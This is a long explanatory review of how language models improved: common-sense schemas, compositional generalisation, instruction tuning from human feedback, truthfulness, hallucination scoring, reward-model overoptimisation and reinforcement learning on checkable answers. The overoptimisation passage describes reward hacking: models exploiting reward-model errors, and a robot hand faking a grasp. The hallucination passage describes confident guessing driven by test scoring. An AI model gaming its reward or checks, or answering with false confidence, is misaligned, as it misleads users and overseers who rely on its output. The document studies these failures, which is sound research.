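Bar-Hillel assumed that people would have to write down the knowledge a machine needed. Training on text avoids this, because knowing how the world works makes the next word easier to predict. After "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase, so she looked for a bigger", a model that has learned how containers work will give a higher probability to "suitcase" or "bag" than to "trophy". Nobody has to state that containers must be larger than their contents, because that fact affects which words people use when they write about packing.

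Next-word prediction also trains a model in grammar. After "The keys to the old cabinet", the next word is much more likely to be "are" than "is". A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", might give "are" a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.30, while one that has learned to match it to the subject, "keys", might give it 90%, for a loss of 0.11. Training therefore pushes the model towards tracking the subject, even though nobody has labelled the subject of any sentence.

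But shortcuts also lower the loss, and they are often easier to learn. A model can predict "fast" after "racing car" from association alone. Deeper knowledge lowers the loss further only where shortcuts fail. A small model trained on little text would therefore plausibly learn mostly shortcuts, while a larger model trained on more text would have the capacity to learn more and enough examples where doing so lowers the loss. That would explain why models trained to predict text did well on schemas only at larger scale.

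### Is form enough for meaning?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They define form as the visible or audible part of language, and meaning as the link between form and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to communicate. In their view, a system trained only on form has no way to discover that link.

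"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. It illustrates this with two people stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Its replies are convincing in small talk. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it cannot work out a useful answer.

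One reply is that the octopus had too little to read. Language models train on a vast amount of text about bears, sticks and self-defence, and current models give sensible advice on fending off a bear. Bender and Koller could answer that the models are reusing advice from people who knew what a bear was. But the less the questions resemble the training text, the harder it is to distinguish such reuse from understanding.

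Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill disagree with the definition. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), they argue that much of a word's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts rather than from an object it points to. For example, "justice" is a meaningful word, although nobody can point to justice. Text contains a lot of information about these relations, so a model could learn at least this part of meaning from it.

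An experiment with the board game Othello shows that a network trained only on sequences of symbols can build a usable model of what produced them. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network to predict the next legal move from lists of earlier moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but the team could read the contents of each square from its internal signals. When they changed those signals to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. Othello moves fully determine the board, so the experiment doesn't show that text determines everything about the world it describes.

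The rest of the disagreement is mostly about how to define meaning. If meaning requires contact with the world, no test score can show that a text-only model has it. Levesque's standard was accuracy on questions, which a model can meet whichever definition is right. Bender and Koller also accepted that other kinds of data could supply that contact, and many current models train on images as well as text.

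### Learning "jump" without learning "jump twice"

The second gap is in applying rules to new combinations of known words. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack a basic feature of human thought. Anyone who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" also understands "jump twice", but a network that learns associations might not.

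*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested this with SCAN, a small artificial language whose 13 words combine into 20,910 commands. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the usual design for machine translation. The table gives the best result on each test.

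| Commands kept out of training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Combinations that include "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences | 20.8% |
| Combinations that include "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last test, the training data repeated "jump" on its own many times and included "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. The networks still almost never carried out "jump twice" correctly. A small translation experiment had a similar result. After training on 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" with its French translation, a network was tested on eight simple variations, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy", and translated only one correctly.

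The much better result for "turn left" suggests why the networks did worse on "jump". Turning left is also part of commands such as "walk left", so the training data included that action in many combinations. It included jumping only by itself, which gave the networks little evidence that "jump" belonged with "walk" and "run". Lake and Baroni acknowledged this and added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3% with 8 examples and 88.4% with 32. A 2018 reply, *Jump to better conclusions*, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. Even so, a person would need no examples of "jump twice", so the networks were clearly learning differently from people.

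### Practice with changing languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) kept a standard transformer but changed its training task. Each round of training used a different miniature language with randomly generated rules, and the network had to answer 10 new questions after seeing 14 solved examples. In one language, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green circle, and "fep" means "repeat the previous word's circle three times". If the examples include "dax fep", the network should work out "wif fep". Because the meanings change every round, the network can't lower its loss by memorising them and has to get better at working out rules from examples.

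After training on 100,000 of these languages, a network with only 1.4 million parameters answered correctly 82.4% of the time in a language it had not seen, compared with 80.7% for 25 people. The scores are close partly because the training answers deliberately included typical human mistakes at about the human rate. In SCAN, Lake and Baroni achieved a similar effect by swapping word meanings between rounds, so that "walk" might sometimes mean jump. The error rate on new "jump" combinations fell to 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same architecture with ordinary training, but the network still got every longer action sequence wrong.

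### Practice with more combinations

Two years later, *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) showed that plain networks can recombine familiar parts without any special training method. The networks were trained on artificial tasks, each a combination of interchangeable parts, and tested on combinations left out of training. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly, from 560 ways to choose 3 parts out of 16 to 906,192 ways to choose 6 out of 32. But the number a network had to train on grew more slowly, and larger networks did better on the combinations left out.

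This result is not obvious, because a larger network also has more room to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Memorising every combination takes space that grows exponentially, but they proved that a network can handle all combinations approximately with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of parts. The general solution therefore becomes much smaller than the memorised one as tasks multiply, though the proof does not guarantee that training will find it.

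Scale worked only if every part appeared in the training data and no group of parts appeared only in isolation from the rest. SCAN's "jump" test breaks the second condition, so the 2023 and 2025 results do not conflict. Redhardt and colleagues (2025) show that more data and larger networks help when the data contain each part in varied combinations. Lake and Baroni (2023) show how to change the training when one word lacks such examples. They swap word meanings so that the network is trained on the jumping action in combinations, labeled with other words.

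*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for pictures. The variety of combinations in the training data mattered, and adding data without adding variety did not have the same effect.

### Large language models and the combinations that remain hard

Evidence is mixed on whether scale helps language models handle new combinations of known words. Large models should have an advantage, because ordinary text contains common words in an enormous variety of combinations. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on translating sentences into formal commands. When they retrained all of a model's parameters for the task, larger models were generally no better at new combinations, and sometimes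 worse. When they put examples in the prompt instead, larger models did better, though much smaller retrained models usually beat them.

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) had a large model break each SCAN command into shorter ones and solve those in order. With 14 worked examples, the model scored at least 99% on every version of SCAN, including the one with longer sequences. The same model scored only 16% when asked to reason step by step without first breaking up the command. The model had the necessary skills, but it combined them using a procedure that people had designed.

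In 2025, image generators still had trouble with pictures that had several specified parts. Redhardt and colleagues asked four generators for scenes such as an object in a container that is itself inside another container, or an animal with fruit for eyes and a particular piece of clothing. The generators handled some kinds of scene much better than others, and other studies have found that performance falls as the number of concepts grows. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP and another pretrained vision model did better than chance on new visual combinations but were far from perfect. These models are older than the best of 2026, which may well do better. Puzzles such as ARC-AGI also test new combinations of rules, but they require several steps of reasoning as well.

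### Verdict under the sorting rule

The pronoun gap closed mostly through *scale*, once text prediction had replaced hand-written knowledge and small labelled datasets. Bar-Hillel and Levesque wrote before that change, so *new signal* also deserves credit for closing the gap they described. Training on large amounts of text was already standard when WinoGrande appeared in 2019, so the later gains count mainly as *scale*. Bar-Hillel was right that a program needs knowledge of the world and that faster hardware alone would not provide it, but he did not foresee that a program could learn much of that knowledge from text people had written for other purposes. Treating a high schema score as proof of general common sense would make common sense a *redefined task*, and the challenge's creators now agree that the score does not prove it.

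SCAN's "jump" test counts as *new signal* because a small network solved it when its training rewarded working out new meanings. Recombination more generally belongs under *scale*, if the training data contains the parts in enough different combinations. The remaining gap is learning from few examples. A person can use a new verb in any sentence after hearing it once, but the first networks to learn this needed 100,000 practice languages or a large part of the written web.

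## Following instructions and telling the truth

A language model can have the knowledge to carry out a request and still not do it, because its training rewards plausible continuations of a text rather than useful replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. When asked about the purpose of a list in some code, it wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing one. The team chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did answer the code question roughly half the time.

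Both continuations are sensible predictions. A web page with one writing assignment often has several, and a question about code may well come from an exam. Text prediction also favours popular mistakes. If people often write that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a model lowers its loss by giving that claim a high probability.

### Training on human preferences

Ouyang and colleagues changed the training signal. They hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 further in three steps:

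1. Contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and the model trained on about 13,000 prompts to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, trained on these rankings to predict which reply people would prefer.
3. The model wrote replies to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring replies more likely.

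The reward model gives each reply y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). For a pair in which people preferred y₁ to y₂, its loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred reply scores 2 and the other scores 1, the reward model gives the human choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. A ranking of four replies yields six such pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

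In the third step, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model after the first step, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from π₀. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also kept Diplodocus close to human play. Suppose β is 0.1 and a reply has become 100 times as likely as it was under π₀. The penalty is then 0.46 points, which the reply has to make up with a higher score. The penalty is meant to stop the model from drifting towards strange replies that the reward model overrates.

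### A small model that people preferred to GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. Comparing models of equal size isolates the effect of the training signal better. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 received a carefully chosen prompt with examples of good replies. The reinforcement learning for this larger InstructGPT took less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's original training.

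Training on just any set of instructions would not have worked as well. The team also trained separate copies of GPT-3 on two large collections of academic language tasks, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. The collections consist largely of questions with answers that are easy to grade, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming.

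The contractors' preferences are a limited standard. Most contractors were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison, and they didn't know why the customer had written the prompt. The main test prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

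People preferred the small model's replies to typical requests, but this did not test whether it could answer difficult factual questions as well as GPT-3. The small model had 1.3 billion parameters, but the system that trained it was larger because it included a reward model with 6 billion. The new training also lowered scores on some public tests of reading and translation. Mixing ordinary text prediction back in reduced these losses but did not remove all of them.

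Following instructions is still one of the clearest cases of *new signal*, because the comparison between models of equal size holds compute nearly fixed. *Scale* played a secondary role, since the method started from a model that had already learned a great deal from text.

### Popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested in *TruthfulQA* whether larger models repeat popular falsehoods more often. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a vague answer that the team counted as true, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

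| GPT-3 version | True answers | Informative answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37% | 73% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 32% | 86% | 19% |
| 6.7 billion | 24% | 96% | 19% |
| 175 billion | 20% | 98% | 18% |
| 175 billion, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58% | 63% | 21% |

A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of the questions, and 87% of the answers were both true and informative.

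The fall from 37% to 20% exaggerates the decline, because "I have no comment" counts as a true answer and the small models avoided many falsehoods by being vague. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose a little with model size and then levelled off. Similarly, the prompt that nearly tripled the largest model's true answers did so mostly by making its answers less informative.

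The choice of questions also put the largest model at a disadvantage, because Lin and colleagues dropped questions that it consistently answered correctly. Of the 817 questions, 437 had been through this filter, but the largest model also did worse than the smallest on the other 380. In a separate family of models not used in the filtering, the share of true answers fell from 44% to 27% as model size increased. Larger models did better when the team changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia. This is good evidence that the falsehoods came from imitating people and not from odd wording.

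Lin and colleagues concluded that scaling up models was less promising than training them to do something other than imitate web text. Results from newer models mostly supported this conclusion. The largest InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. An Anthropic model improved with size when it was trained to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, it got worse with size, as GPT-3 had.

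Truthfulness on these questions therefore belongs mainly under *new signal*. However, Gopher, which was trained on more carefully filtered text, also began to improve at its largest sizes, so better data may provide some of the benefit. Human preferences are also not the same as truth. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, whose replies people preferred to GPT-3's, was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

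### When larger models do worse

If better text prediction makes a model worse at a task, its training objective may be rewarding the wrong behaviour. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find such tasks, with a top prize of $100,000. The contest received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. No entry met the criteria for a higher prize.

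People find the winning tasks easy. In one, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones were more likely to correct it, probably because they had learned normal wording more strongly. In another, the prompt redefines π as 462, and the model must answer a question that depends on the new value. McKenzie and colleagues thought that models failed other tasks because they imitated bad human logic, did an easier, similar task instead, or followed misleading examples in the prompt.

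In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) then tried the 11 tasks on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance still fell on four tasks, fell and then rose again on six, and rose throughout on one. Their suggested explanation, which they did not test, is that small models can do neither the real task nor the easier one that resembles it, medium-sized models can do only the easier one, and the largest can tell the two apart.

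The best scores on these tasks were often still close to guessing, so scale had not solved them. Changing the prompt helped more. With a single worked example, performance no longer fell steadily with model size on any of the four remaining tasks. When the example also spelled out the reasoning, models of every size scored almost 100% on one of the logic tasks. At least some of the failures therefore came from how the models used their abilities, not from a lack of ability.

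Inverse scaling still occurs. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found it on 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems in several standard benchmarks, in models with up to 405 billion parameters. The study selected these problems because larger models did worse on them, so some of the results may be due to chance. Worse performance at larger scale is a reason to suspect the training objective, but it does not show that performance will keep falling as models grow.

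### Why tests reward guessing

A stranger's birthday poses a different problem, because a model has no popular misconception to repeat and no pattern for working out the date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call confident falsehoods like these hallucinations.

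Text prediction is part of the cause. A model that has seen many birthdays learns that a date follows "was born on", even when it has not learned which date. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the resulting errors for well-calibrated models, meaning roughly those whose probabilities match how often things occur. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict text very badly.

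Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to do this, because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one admits when it doesn't know and the other guesses, the first scores 60, while the second averages 70 and ranks higher despite giving an average of 30 wrong answers.

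Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if their confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If p is the probability of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The honest model still scores 60, while the guessing model averages 60 + 10 − 90 = −20. Answering is still worthwhile at 80% confidence, because the expected score is 0.2.

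The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show how many real hallucinations come from the way tests are scored. A penalty also helps only if a model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy well, but afterwards they matched less well. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adds that a wrong answer may come from a learned misconception rather than a random guess. The model may then have high confidence in the answer, and a penalty for guessing would not stop it from answering.

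More direct evidence comes from *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), which gave models some reward for answering "I don't know" during reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

### Guessing rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses a scoring system much like the one Kalai and colleagues recommend. Its AA-Omniscience test rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining to answer. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly.

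In one set of 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly therefore gets 20% of all questions wrong if its hallucination rate is 50%, and about 7% wrong if the rate is 17%.

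Knowing more facts and guessing less are largely separate achievements. The hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Accuracy hardly changed, at 56% for the older model and 55% for the newer one in Artificial Analysis's results. Together, these figures imply about 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. In later Artificial Analysis results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, while MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%.

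A low rate alone is not much of an achievement, because a model that declines every question scores 0%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline. The remaining challenge is to answer as many questions as the best models do while guessing as little as the most careful ones. Scale helps models answer more questions, but guessing less seems to depend more on what training rewards.

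### Too much optimisation against a reward model

Human feedback also creates new errors. Given a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT's reply was that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they told contractors to reward humility. The reward model may have learned to score hedging highly in general, and reinforcement learning would then have produced more of it.

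Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how severe this kind of problem can become. Asking people to judge every reply would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

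The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller reward model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty in InstructGPT's training). If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7. By the time d reaches 7.4, the score is back to zero, and the optimised model is no better than the original.

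The true score can fall only if the reward model's errors get worse as replies become less like those in its training data. For example, if longer replies are usually better in the comparisons, a reward model may learn to favour length, and reinforcement learning then produces replies that are far too long. Adversarial attacks exploit similar errors in image classifiers. Random errors would not explain the fall. If they varied as much as the true quality of the replies, about half of each gain in the reward model's score would be real, and the true score would keep rising.

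Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance. The penalty for drifting did not raise the model's best gold score. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that other settings might give a different result.

Collecting new comparisons during training should help more, because the reward model then learns from the kinds of replies the language model currently produces. Under simplifying assumptions, using k reward models in succession adds βd log k to the final gold score. In the example above, using four would raise the score from zero to about 5.1. This gain is projected rather than measured, and the formula must fail for large k.

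Later researchers tried training directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, and Gao and colleagues' formula fitted it well. Correcting for the length of replies did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues had found no explicit law for how the effect depends on the number of comparisons, so it is still hard to say how much human feedback would be enough.

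Even unlimited comparisons would not remove the errors people make when they judge. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look like it was grasping a ball without grasping it. Their experiment could not measure such errors, because the gold model's scores were correct by definition. For some tasks, such as mathematics and programming, developers can have a computer check the answer instead of relying on human impressions.

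## Multi-step reasoning and training on checkable answers

One wrong step usually spoils a long calculation. Until late 2024, language models were unreliable at problems with many steps, such as competition mathematics, and several prominent researchers argued that larger models of the same kind would stay unreliable. Developers then began large-scale training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 help separate the effect of that training from the effect of better text prediction.

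### Three predictions of failure

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that high scores on a task are poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can achieve them with enough training data. He thought a better measure was how efficiently a system picks up new skills, and he published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to test this. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old ones helps little.

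Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning, and his colleagues argued in 2024 that language models cannot plan or check their own plans. In one of the group's tests, a model must give a sequence of moves that rearranges stacked blocks. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words, which left the puzzle's logic unchanged, the models failed almost every time. Kambhampati proposed that the model only suggest plans and a separate program check them.

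Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a mathematical argument in talks in 2023. If each new token has a probability e of taking an answer beyond repair, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

The same formula applies to reasoning steps. With a 1% chance of error at each step, a 200-step solution would be correct only 13% of the time. LeCun thought models that generate one token at a time could not avoid this without a major redesign.

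His formula assumes that the model never corrects an error. If the model corrected nine errors out of ten, the effective error rate would be 0.1% per step, and the 200-step solution would be correct 82% of the time. Similarly, small mistakes by driving programs compounded unless the programs learned to recover. A language model trained on ordinary text gets little practice at recovering, because published solutions rarely include the author's mistakes.

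### Marking a group of answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers lets a model practise on its own attempts. The version that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made popular works like this:

1. Give the model a problem and sample a group of solutions.
2. Have a computer mark each one, by comparing the final answer with the known answer or by running the code on test cases. A correct solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
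3. Compare each reward with the average for the group.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to make the above-average solutions more likely and the others less likely.

The comparison in step 3 gives each solution an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward for solution i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If it gets seven right, the single failure has an advantage of −2.65 and each success only 0.38. The rarer result in a group therefore has the larger effect per solution.

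If all eight solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A program that never scored in Montezuma's Revenge had the same difficulty. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. It also doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a solution, because every token receives the same advantage, even those in a bad step of a solution that happened to end correctly.

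Earlier systems usually trained a second network, called a critic, to estimate how well an answer was going. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without a critic in more than 1,200 runs. The critic helped most when each update used few solutions. With large groups of solutions, training without a critic often caught up, and at large budgets it could match the critic with less compute.

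An automatic check of an answer is harder to exploit than a reward model trained on human preferences. The check can still be wrong, since a program may pass its tests without doing what the user wanted.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 models reports an unusually clean test. The company took DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned to predict text, and trained it on checkable problems without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The training rewarded correct answers and reasoning set out in the required format.

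The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a demanding mathematics competition for American school students. When it answered each question 64 times and submitted its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. During training, its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches. It learned to do this because longer, self-correcting solutions earned more reward, not by imitating examples. LeCun's formula leaves out this kind of recovery from mistakes.

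*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced some self-correcting remarks before reinforcement learning, so the training did not create this behaviour from nothing.

The new training used far less compute than the training before it. DeepSeek later reported that R1-Zero took about 101,000 hours of chip time, less than 4% of the 2.8 million hours used to train DeepSeek-V3. As with InstructGPT, a small amount of training on a new signal produced a large improvement. R1, the more polished version that DeepSeek released, performed as well as OpenAI's o1, according to Epoch AI.

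### Equal loss and unequal ability

The best evidence on the leading American models comes from two articles published within two weeks of each other. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Both articles discuss whether laboratories should use loss to limit the pace of development, but their data are also relevant to the older question of scale.

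Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that OpenAI's figure is the average loss per token. At a loss of 0.904, the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of 40%, and at 0.876, 42%. OpenAI measures the loss on its own private code. In *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, one staff member says this code makes a good test because "we know [it] is not out there".

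Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table uses figures from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), two accounts of Kaplan's article. The last column gives Epoch AI's public scores, which follow the same trend.

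| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only models from the same company can be compared.

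An index like this works much as an examiner would compare students who had sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the function that InstructGPT's reward model used to turn scores into probabilities. If a is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of success. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The size of a point depends on these choices, so a score of 149 doesn't mean that o3 is 17% more capable than GPT-4o.

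From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed, but the score on Anthropic's index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. On Epoch AI's index, the same differences are 18 and 9 points, and the margins of error for GPT-4.5 and o3 do not overlap. The three Claude models follow the same pattern. So between 2024 and early 2025, models improved a great deal for reasons that pretraining loss does not measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

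It is hard to be more precise than "much" because OpenAI may have changed other parts of its training between the two models, and o3 also writes out far more reasoning before it answers. Compute also wasn't held fixed. OpenAI (2025) announced that, for o3, it had increased both the compute for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning per answer by another factor of ten, and that performance was still improving. Scale helped again once the new training signal was in place, as it had with self-play in Go.

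The index may also make the progress look more general than it was. Progress sped up on three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined in 2026 when reasoning models arrived, but all three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which uses unusual machine-learning problems and allows only five attempts and no outside tools, although that measure had only about a year of data from earlier models.

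### Pretraining speeds up in 2026

Better text prediction also helped. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's index. If scores kept rising at that rate as loss fell, a model without the new training would match o3 at a loss of about 0.84. This estimate extrapolates from only two models, but it suggests that pretraining alone might eventually have matched o3.

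In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, analysed OpenAI's data. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732. Anthropic's loss also fell, from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for its best internal model.

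It was therefore premature to conclude in 2025 that pretraining had stopped mattering. Pachocki goes further, arguing that the techniques built on top of pretraining are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. But that model presumably also had extensive reinforcement learning, so it is hard to separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

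Loss can also fall without more compute. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some of the most capable, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, an older model. Better data and training methods must have provided much of the gain.

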